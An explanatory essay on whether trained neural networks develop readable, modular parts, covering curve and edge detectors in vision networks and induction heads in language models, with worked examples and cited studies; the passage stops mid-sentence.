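# Do Neural Networks Develop Readable, Modular Structure, and When Does Training Favour It?

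## What does it mean for a neural network to have readable, modular structure?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers choose the general form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training usually rewards accurate outputs, whether or not a person can follow how the network produces them. Researchers have nevertheless found parts in trained networks whose roles are easy to describe. Vision networks contain edge detectors, which respond to a boundary between light and dark, and language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. Researchers disagree about how much of a network consists of such parts and why they form.

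### Networks and training

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Training starts from random weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and its gradient gives, for every weight, how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step downhill, many times over:

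θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the quantity that training minimises and η for the step size, or learning rate. Each step depends only on the slope of L at the current weights. A much better set of weights may exist elsewhere, but it doesn't affect training unless a downhill path leads to it.

Two kinds of network come up often in this field. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its MLP layers, which are ordinary blocks of neurons, process each token separately. Each layer adds its output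 to a running sum called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that sum.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in a neural network. In their view, networks are hard to understand because they are complex, and opacity has little to do with it.

### Features, circuits and ablation

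Much of the vocabulary for the parts of a network comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1. In that essay, a feature is a function that assigns a number to each input, such as the degree to which a curve is present at some spot. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a fixed weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

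Their best-developed case is a family of curve detectors, each tuned to one orientation. A five-by-five grid of weights links an early, crude curve detector to a later, better one. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. To test this interpretation, the team drew artificial curves, rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next one started, and built a substitute circuit with hand-set weights that closely mimicked the original. Tests like these give "readable" a usable meaning. A unit or circuit is readable if a person can briefly state its role and that statement correctly predicts what it does on new inputs.

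Some neurons fail such tests. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They suspect that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers often use ablation, which means fixing a unit at zero or at its average value and measuring how much performance drops. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020) note in *Selectivity considered harmful* that a network may hold several copies of an essential part, in which case losing one copy does little harm. Ablation also cannot show whether the network needed to acquire the unit, because the network was trained with the unit in place. A stricter test, from neuroscience, is the double dissociation, in which removing one part impairs task A but not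 task B, and removing another part does the reverse.

### Readable units, independent parts and reuse

Discussions of orderly networks often conflate three properties: units that a person can read, parts that work independently, and a single mechanism used wherever the network needs it. A network can have some of these properties without the others. To illustrate this, a hypothetical network takes four numbers a, b, c and d as inputs and should output the sums a+b and c+d.

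Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that each add weighted inputs. If one computes a+b and the other computes c+d, both are readable and each works without the other. But the network has no reuse, because it contains two adders that do the same thing.

Now suppose one neuron computes the total, a+b+c+d, and the other computes the difference between the pairs, a+b−c−d. The outputs are still correct, because half the sum of these two activations is a+b and half their difference is c+d. Each neuron still has a one-line description, but each output now depends on both neurons. With the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, fixing the first neuron at zero changes the outputs from 3 and 7 to −2 and 2.

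Independent parts need not be readable either. If we replace each adder in the original design with fifty neurons whose irregular responses combine to give the right sum, nobody could briefly say what a given neuron does. But no weight connects the two blocks, so each still works if the other is removed. If we keep only one block and feed it first a and b, then c and d, the network has no readable neurons and no separate parts for the two sums.

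Real networks show some of the same separations. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks on this pair of sums (modulo 100), froze the weights, and searched for those that each sum required. In a feedforward network, removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20% and left the second at 94%. The network had built two largely independent adders. Whether networks shared weights depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on whether the operations were alike. The researchers' explanation is that a network with a shared adder must also route each pair of numbers to it and each answer to the right place, and ordinary weights must learn the routing and the arithmetic together.

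*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from Berkeley, first looks for modules in a network's wiring, as groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside it. The wiring alone doesn't establish that a group performs a comprehensible sub-task. A group can also specialise without being able to work alone. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), where groups of neurons compete during training, dense training produced specialists that relied on one another, while a sparse version produced groups that could each work on their own.

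Modules can also exist when no individual neuron belongs to one. In the total-and-difference network, no single neuron represents the sum a+b, but a direction in activation space does, and removing that direction leaves c+d intact. Mixed neurons alone are therefore weak evidence that a network's computations are entangled. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) search trained networks for modules like this, which are rotated relative to the neurons.

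### Four possible causes

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of any training run: the architecture, the data, the objective (the loss plus any penalties) and the learning rule, which includes the random starting weights and settings such as the learning rate. Any of these, not just the loss, could be responsible for a readable or separable part.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps, on eleven cognitive tasks, and varied the nonlinear function inside the neurons. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of two unrelated tasks. With tanh, which squeezes every sum into the range from −1 to 1, 30% did. On a score of how selectively ablation damages each task, groups of neurons reached 0.59 in the softplus network and 0.00 in the tanh network. Rotating the tanh network's activations raised its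 score to 0.37. The tasks were the same in both networks, so the choice of nonlinear function determined whether the modules lined up with neurons.

The data are another possible source of structure. Natural images share statistical regularities across many scales, and word frequencies follow a similar law in many languages. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that similarities between separately trained networks may come from such regularities. They also report that the learning rule's settings affect the path of training and properties of the finished network, such as how much it can be compressed.

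### Two strong claims

*Zoom In* made three claims, which it presented as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in four vision architectures, but they described their evidence for universality as anecdotal and left open whether such low-level features were typical or exceptional. They did not claim that readable structure must appear because it lowers the loss.

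The evidence has since grown but hasn't settled the question. According to Simon and colleagues, networks with different starting weights, widths and architectures often develop similar internal representations, and the similarity increases with network size and performance. They add that the extent of this convergence is unknown and depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Even when two networks closely resemble each other, both can be unreadable.

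Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the opposite claim in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He writes that we have no idea what goes on inside "the giant inscrutable matrices and tensors of floating-point numbers". (A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, here the weights of a layer.) Yudkowsky claims both that the matrices are opaque and that the thinking inside them is probably alien, so it would translate badly into human concepts even if people could see it. Better tools for inspecting networks would help with the opacity but might not make alien thinking any easier to understand.

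In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 reply on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argued that the difficulty comes mostly from the domain a model learns rather than from its matrices. A model that predicts all of human writing has to represent whatever people write about, so on this argument any other system that predicted the same text equally well would be just as hard to read. 1a3orn added that matrix arithmetic is easier to inspect than the known alternatives, such as brain-like networks whose units fire at irregular times, and compared the slogan to an astronomer in 1600 complaining of inscrutable stars with the tables from which Kepler would derive his laws in front of him.

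1a3orn's reply is persuasive about how much content a language model holds, but its central comparison is with systems that nobody had built. The quantity of content also cannot fully explain how readable a network is, since the softplus and tanh networks learned the same domain and differed greatly in how far single neurons specialised. The successes 1a3orn lists, including small networks that researchers had fully reverse-engineered, do count against the absolute form of the slogan. However, 1a3orn also concedes that nobody had deciphered the vast majority of weights in large models.

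### The argument from usefulness

People usually explain a particular part of a network by arguing that the network has a lower loss with the part than without it, that gradient descent lowers the loss, and that trained networks therefore contain the part. The conclusion needs three more premises, which people seldom state.

A useful part can form only if gradient descent can find it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Standard training gave under 1% accuracy. The same architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first spelled out the intermediate steps and then gradually dropped them. In the successful network, first-layer heads attend to pairs of digits and store their products, and second-layer heads retrieve the products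 needed for each digit of the answer. Under standard training, the network soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, later learned one more, and never learned the four in the middle. A twelve-layer model failed in the same way. Adding a loss term that rewarded a correct running sum fixed the problem. The architecture could therefore implement a mechanism that would have lowered the loss, but plain gradient descent did not find it.

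Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty of learning multiplication to long-range dependencies between digits, while *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to writing the digits in a single row. The latter reports that a two-dimensional layout, with a rule that uses only neighbouring cells, needs just 321 parameters. On either explanation, the usefulness of a structure was not enough for training to find it.

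There must also be no competing mechanism that uses fewer resources or is easier for training to reach. The number of weights is only one factor, since a mechanism may also occupy neurons that other tasks need, or lie further from the network's starting point than a cruder one. The networks that Csordás and colleagues studied learned two separate adders, although one shared adder looks more efficient to an engineer.

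The last premise is that the result takes a form people recognise. The loss depends only on outputs, so it cannot distinguish the invented network with a neuron for each sum from the one that computes a total and a difference, because their outputs are the same. With suitable scaling, the two networks also have the same sum of squared weights, so the common penalty on that sum cannot distinguish them either. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights would favour the network with a neuron for each sum.

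People also make the reverse inference, that a network needs a part because the part is readable. Naomi Saphra, who studies how networks change during training, compares such explanations to just-so stories in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023). One example is class-selective neurons, which respond much more strongly to one category of image than to the rest. Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty on this selectivity to the loss. In one network, test accuracy rose by more than two percentage points; in another, selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues found in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) that selectivity in a larger network rose sharply in the first few passes through the data, then fell in all but the last layers. Suppressing it from the start did significant harm, but suppressing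 it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. They describe the remaining class-selective neurons as vestiges of a phase in which they had been useful.

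## Why do edge detectors appear in vision networks?

Edge detectors are the best-established readable parts of trained networks. According to Olah and colleagues, it is widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn them in the first layer. Edge detectors are also simple enough to write out in full, and researchers have obtained them with several different objectives, so they are a good case for comparing the possible causes of readable structure.

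### A filter that responds to an edge

A filter in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has (−1, 0, 1) in every row. The network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. On a patch whose rows are all (0, 0, 1), dark on the left and bright on the right, each row contributes 1 and the output is 3. On a uniform patch, the negative and positive weights cancel, so the output is 0 however bright the patch is. A horizontal edge, with two dark rows above a bright one, also gives 0. The reversed vertical edge, with rows of (1, 0, 0), gives −3, which a ReLU turns into 0. The network needs a second filter, with the signs swapped, to detect that edge.

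An edge-detecting filter suits photographs because neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and have similar brightness. Most patches are nearly uniform, and the filter's output on them is close to zero. The output is large only at the few places where brightness changes sharply, which often lie on the outline of an object. Brightening the whole patch by a fixed amount leaves the output unchanged, so later layers receive a signal that depends less on the lighting.

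This explains why an edge detector would be useful, but not why networks learn edge detectors rather than other filters that ignore uniform brightness, such as a checkerboard of positive and negative weights or a wave that crosses the whole image.

### Edges as a sparse code

An early answer came from neuroscience. Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to edges or bars at one position and orientation. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to derive this behaviour from the statistics of natural images. They assumed that a patch I(x,y) is approximately a weighted sum of small fixed pictures φᵢ, called basis functions, and minimised

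E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The coefficients aᵢ change from patch to patch. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its strength and σ its scale. One choice for S is the absolute value. With σ = 1, S then sums to 1 for the coefficients (1, 0) and to 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), although the two pairs have almost the same sum of squares. The penalty therefore favours sparse codes, in which a few coefficients are large and the rest are near zero. Two other choices of S gave similar results.

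Training alternated between two steps. For each patch, the algorithm held the basis functions fixed and found the coefficients that minimised E. It then adjusted the basis functions slightly to reduce E, averaging over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions, starting from random values, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the vast majority of the basis functions were localised and oriented, meaning that each was a short strip of light and dark at one place and angle. Together they covered a range of positions, orientations and scales.

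The sparseness penalty contains nothing about edges. Olshausen and Field also ran the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels when the images were composed of a few isolated pixels, and gratings, which are striped waves that fill the patch, when the images were composed of a few gratings. The penalty thus led the algorithm to recover whatever components the images were sparsely built from. It learned edges from natural scenes because edges make up a large part of them.

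### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows what happens without the sparseness penalty. It finds the direction along which image patches vary most, then, among the directions at right angles to the first, the one along which they vary most, and so on. For any number of components, no other linear code reconstructs the patches with a smaller average squared error. Yet the principal components of natural images are mostly waves that spread across the whole patch, and very few resemble the filters of simple cells.

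PCA misses edges because it uses only the covariance of the pixels, which records how each pair of pixels varies together. In natural images, covariance captures how strong the waves of each frequency are, but not how they line up. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, explain that an edge consists of many waves of different frequencies whose phases match at the edge's position. Scrambling the phases turns the picture into cloudy noise but leaves the strength of every wave unchanged. Olshausen and Field reported that the principal components of such noise look identical to those of natural images, so PCA cannot be detecting edges.

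Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge detectors with a different method, independent component analysis (ICA). ICA searches for filters whose outputs are statistically independent, so that knowing one output gives no information about the others. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. If u is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and v is u², the two have zero correlation even though u determines v completely. Requiring zero correlation is not enough to single out one set of filters, because many sets produce uncorrelated outputs on natural images, including the waves of PCA and a set of tiny filters that each compare one pixel with its neighbours.

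Bell and Sejnowski trained their independent component analysis (ICA) algorithm on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. The algorithm passed each filter's output through an S-shaped function and adjusted the filters to maximise the joint entropy of these transformed outputs, a measure of how unpredictable they are together. Most of the 144 filters it learned were localised and oriented. Their outputs were also sparser than those of the alternatives. Kurtosis, which is high when values are mostly near zero and occasionally very large, averaged 10.04 for the ICA filters and 3.74 for filters from principal component analysis (PCA).

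Sparseness and independence overlap as explanations. Bell and Sejnowski acknowledge that using the S-shaped function amounts to assuming that the independent components are sparse, but they add that ICA without this assumption would still find mostly sparse components in natural images. The way the images were prepared also affected the results. On their own images, the basis functions that correspond to the filters were oriented but not localised. On Olshausen's images, which he had filtered to even out the strength of different frequencies and remove the finest detail, the same algorithm produced localised basis functions at several scales.

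### From edges to curves in image classifiers

Edge detectors form in networks trained to classify photographs, even though the loss has no term for reconstructing the image and ordinary training includes no term for sparse or independent activations. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 first-layer filters of 11 by 11 pixels. Many are striped patches at various angles and scales, and others are blobs of contrasting colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor filters, which are waves that fade with distance from their centre and are a standard mathematical model of simple cells.

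Later layers combine edges into larger shapes. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found curve-detecting neurons in four successive layers of InceptionV1 and focused on ten in layer 3b. They stress that training gave the network no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons, since the loss depended only on image categories, which are many steps removed from curves.

A researcher must know what the neurons in the previous layer respond to before interpreting the weights of such a neuron. A weight might then show, for example, that an early curve detector at a certain position and angle excites the later neuron. The curve of positive weights that Olah and colleagues found comes from early detectors at similar angles, while those at opposing angles inhibit the later neuron. The pattern rotates for a detector tuned to another angle, so one description covers the whole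 family of detectors. InceptionV1 carries out this step in two stages with a ReLU between them, but the researchers simplified it by multiplying the two sets of weights together as if the ReLU were absent. They also left many small weights unexplained.

*Curve Detectors* tests how well the label "curve detector" predicts a neuron's behaviour. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them, and his categories separated cleanly by activation. However, the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that weakly activate it contain no obvious curve. When the team weighted each response by its size, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. The team thinks labelling errors and noisy images explain most of the rest, and a separate visualisation revealed faint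 curves that Cammarata had missed. The neuron's response to artificial curves was also fragile, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift its activation by several standard deviations.

The substitute circuit with hand-set weights, described in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), is a stronger test. Its edge filters feed line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. The trained and hand-made neurons responded similarly to the same artificial curves across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the description captures the main algorithm, because the researchers derived the substitute's weights from the description instead of copying them from the trained network. But the hand-made neurons tolerate changes of colour and texture less well than the originals, so the description omits part of what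 training produced.

The family of neurons also did not include every curve feature. Its ten neurons leave gaps in the range of angles, which *Curve Detectors* attributes partly to other neurons that each respond to curves at two angles. Gorton (2024) searched the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, so it applies Olshausen and Field's idea to activations instead of pixels. Gorton found more curve features that were missing from the known family, and also found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable contribute to readable features. Inspecting one neuron at a time therefore underestimates how much readable structure there is, even in these early layers.

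### What a bottleneck changes

Early visual processing does not have to begin with edges. The output neurons of the retina typically have a centre-surround response, which compares a spot with the ring around it. A 3 by 3 version would have 8 in the middle and −1 in the other eight positions. Like the edge filter, it gives 0 on a uniform patch, but it responds equally to horizontal and vertical edges. In mammals, sharply oriented responses appear later, in the visual cortex.

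Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, tested whether the narrowness of the optic nerve could explain this order. They trained convolutional networks to sort small greyscale photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. The first two layers represented the retina, and the later ones the visual cortex. To simulate optic nerves of different widths, they varied the number of channels in the second layer, where a channel is the set of outputs that one filter produces across the image. They estimated which pattern each channel responded to by slightly altering each pixel of a blank image and measuring how the channel's activation changed.

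When the second layer had 32 channels, as many as the layers around it, it developed mostly oriented filters. When it had four, two or one, its filters became centre-surround, and mostly oriented filters appeared in the third layer. These oriented neurons received input mainly from centre-surround neurons lying along the direction of the edge, as the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed for the brain. When the network had two narrow layers in a row, both became centre-surround, and oriented filters appeared in the first wide layer after them.

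A plausible reason is that an edge code needs a separate channel for each orientation, whereas a single centre-surround channel carries information about edges at every orientation. The wide layer that follows has enough channels to separate the orientations. Accuracy increased with the number of channels in the narrow layer, so its width did limit the network.

Reducing the number of channels reduces both the number of different filters and the total number of neurons. To separate these effects, Lindsey and colleagues removed the rule that a channel must use the same weights at every position. Each neuron in the first two layers could then learn its own filter, but the total number of neurons stayed small. Centre-surround filters still formed, with one group responding to bright spots and the other to dark spots. The limit on neurons was therefore enough to produce them. However, this network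 had too many weights to train from scratch, so the researchers started with a trained convolutional network and replaced its first two layers.

The number of layers after the bottleneck also mattered. When there were few, the retinal part discarded more of the image and began to separate the object categories, whereas with many it transmitted the image more faithfully and the later layers separated the categories. With no convolutional layers after the bottleneck, the filters varied from run to run and were hard to interpret. The early filters therefore depended on how much capacity the network had and where that capacity was, even when the data and classification task were the same.

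### What remains when the labels are random

Researchers can also isolate the influence of the images by giving each training image a random label, so that nothing in the image helps to predict the label. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reported that standard networks can still fit such labels perfectly by memorising them. If the early layers still develop structure, that structure cannot come from recognising objects.

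Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved that some structure does develop. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero and the initial weights favour no direction, training on random labels aligns the covariance of the first-layer weights with the covariance of the data. In the usual case, this means that the two have the same principal components.

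The proof relies on symmetry. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the parts of a neuron's weights that lie along two different principal components of the data. Reversing the sign of component i in every input leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Random labels contain no information about direction and gradient descent treats all directions alike, so the distribution of trained weights must also stay the same when wᵢ changes sign. This gives

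E[wᵢwⱼ] = −E[wᵢwⱼ] = 0

where E denotes an average over neurons and training runs. The weights therefore vary independently of one another along these axes, in the limited sense of having no correlation. The theorem does not fix how much they vary along each axis. In experiments, the variation usually rose with the variation of the data along that axis and then fell again for the largest components.

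Maennel and colleagues also observed the alignment in real photographs, with both random and genuine labels. Their explanation for genuine labels is that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels reveals almost nothing about the category of the whole image, so even a genuine label is close to random relative to the input of a first-layer filter.

Networks pretrained on random labels often learned a second set of images faster than networks trained from scratch, even after the researchers removed the effect of larger weights. In a simple network, replacing the pretrained first-layer filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance preserved almost all of the benefit. In a network with three convolutional layers, the researchers skipped pretraining and built all three layers' filters from the covariance of each layer's inputs, which raised test accuracy after 100 training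 steps from 31% to 40%.

Training on random labels shows that image statistics shape the early layers even without a meaningful task, but not that it produces readable edge detectors. The alignment concerns covariance, the same pairwise information that PCA uses, and phase-scrambled noise has the same covariance as natural images but no edges. The theorem even assumes Gaussian data, which have no structure beyond covariance. Maennel and colleagues also note that the alignment is not visible in individual filters and emerges only from the statistics of many.

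In some settings, by contrast, neurons in the later layers became so specialised to the memorised images that many stopped responding when training moved to new ones. This slowed learning, though wider layers reduced the problem.

### How much each cause contributes

The training images are the best-supported explanation, since Olshausen and Field obtained pixels, gratings or edges from one algorithm by changing only its data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* showed that classification networks can fit even images with shuffled pixels, with a different shuffle for each image. Shuffling destroys the contours, so a low training loss does not in itself require edge detectors, though they are a good solution for data that contain edges.

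The sparseness penalty was decisive for linear reconstruction, which produces the waves of PCA without it, but it seems much less important in classifiers. When Lindsey and colleagues added noise to the images and penalised the absolute size of the activations in the retinal layers, networks without a bottleneck kept oriented filters at every setting that still allowed them to do their task. It is less clear why classifiers favour edges without such a penalty. ReLUs already set many activations to zero, and outlines help to identify objects, but none of these experiments separates the two influences.

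Features in deeper layers appear to depend more on the training task. Training on unlabelled image patches is enough to produce edge detectors, and Olah and colleagues found curve detectors both in networks trained to recognise places and in networks trained on ImageNet's objects. More specific features match the training categories more closely. For example, InceptionV1 has many neurons that detect parts of dogs, and it was trained on ImageNet to distinguish more than a hundred kinds of dog.

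Edge detectors can form without convolution, as they did in the models of Olshausen and Field and of Bell and Sejnowski. Both models were trained on small image patches, though, so no filter could span a whole scene, and the small filters of a convolutional network impose a similar limit. Convolution mainly lets the network learn an edge detector once and apply it everywhere. The width of the layers affects whether that detector appears in the first layer or only after a centre-surround stage.

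## Why do language models learn to copy earlier tokens?

Induction heads are simple, readable parts that appear in one language model after another, much as edge detectors do in vision networks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token, in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Texts repeat names, phrases and whole sentences, so a model that can reuse what followed a token last time will often have a lower loss, even though the training objective doesn't mention copying.

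### Two heads in two layers

At each position in the text, an attention head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It then averages the values, with the most weight on the positions whose keys match best, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

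Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into two tokens, "Dur" and "sley". If a story mentions "Mr Dursley" and some sentences later reaches "Mrs Dur", the next token is likely to be "sley", and two attention heads together can predict it.

A previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The position of the first "sley" then encodes both its own token, "sley", and the token before it, "Dur". In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "Dur", and compares it with keys that encode each position's preceding token. The best match is the position of the first "sley". The value at that position encodes "sley", so the head's output raises the probability of "sley" as the next token.

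This procedure works for any tokens, not only the name, so the same weights complete any sequence of the form A B … A with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behaviour on a sequence of random tokens shown twice. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and its output must make that token more likely. An induction head is readable in a strong sense, because a one-line description correctly predicts what it does even on random tokens, which look nothing like the training text.

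The standard design needs two layers because a first-layer key depends only on the token at its own position. The key at "sley" contains no information about "Dur", so a first-layer query for "Dur" could find the earlier "Dur" but not the token after it. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, cite work showing that a single layer can do the task only if its width grows exponentially.

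Two layers can also produce the behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that one head attends to the previous "Dur" and retrieves its position in the text, and a later head shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### How much copying lowers the loss

When a random sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is shown twice, a model that cannot copy can do no better than give every token a probability of 1/50,000, for a loss of ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8 nats per token. A model that copies has the same loss on the first half but almost none on the second, since a correct prediction made with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.01 nats. Its average loss is therefore about 5.4 nats per token. The exact figure is slightly higher because the model cannot tell that the repeat has started until it sees the first repeated token, so that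 token still has a loss of 10.8 nats. For a sequence of 50 tokens, this raises the average to about 5.5.

Ordinary text repeats itself less faithfully, and a wrong copy has a cost. Suppose the model's other knowledge gives B a probability of q, but B actually follows a repeated A in a fraction r of cases. If the model raises its probability for B from q to r and scales down the others to compensate, it saves on average

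r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

nats each time A recurs. With q = 0.02, the saving is 3.2 nats when r = 0.9 but only 0.08 nats when r = 0.1.

Olsson and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once induction heads had formed, their model was much better at completing "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

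### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 34 transformers with one to 40 layers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without any change to its weights. They measured this as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th.

In models with two or more layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats within a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improved.

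The coincidence in timing could have a common cause. Perhaps the model learns at that point to combine layers in general, which would make many two-layer mechanisms possible at once. To probe the connection, the team changed the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁, with s between 0 and 1

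When s is small, the key at "sley" mostly carries information about "Dur", so one layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with these "smeared keys" went through the abrupt change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. Ordinary one-layer models therefore lacked keys with information about the preceding token, rather than depth itself.

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. The team regards the ablations as only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, where in-context learning could also arise from interactions between MLP and attention layers.

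"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" has no ablations for its full-scale models and only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so its case for large models rests mainly on correlation and on their resemblance to small ones. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences and also did something more abstract, such as matching words across English, French and German. These few examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but they don't show that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

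In later ablations, the effect of removing induction heads varied between models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing every induction head reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed only the strongest induction head from each of several small models. This had a clear effect in three of them and little or none in the GPT-2 family, and removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage.

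The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that none of these results can show that forming the circuit caused the ability to develop, which is a usual limit of ablation.

### Why the change is sudden

An induction head is of little use until a previous-token head supplies its keys. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how these parts develop together. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to label the third character. The researchers assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so the network could not memorise them.

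The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The loss stayed near this level for a long time, then fell abruptly almost to zero as induction heads formed.

To isolate the causes, the researchers fixed some of the network's internal computations at their ideal values from the start of training, so it had to learn only the rest. They concluded that three parts interact. The first layer must attach information about each item to the one after it, and the second must both match the query to the right position and copy the label it finds there. When the researchers supplied the other parts, the network learned to match or to copy smoothly, without a long plateau.

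A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why the parts hold one another back. Let a, b and c stand for the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be

L = ½(1 − abc)²

The slope of the loss with respect to a is −(1 − abc)bc. If all three strengths are 0.1, the slope is about −0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is −0.9, so gradient descent increases a about 90 times as fast. The finished circuit may reduce the loss on a repeated token by several nats, but at the start of training, when all three parts are weak, a small improvement to any one of them reduces it very little. Progress speeds up as the parts grow together.

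Two other studies support the idea that the jump comes from the circuit's own dynamics. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities, of which three grow large and together form an induction head. Training only those three gave very similar dynamics and was slightly faster. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the training examples that most influenced induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the critical window, so a sudden influx of special data does not set off the jump.

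Singh and colleagues also found that their network built more induction heads than the task required. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, yet removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the weaker heads could replace it. The extra heads mainly sped up learning. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head to operate throughout training, the network still learned the task, but more slowly.

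### Predicting when the heads form

Aoyama and colleagues found that two training settings predict when induction heads appear. If B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, the heads form after about

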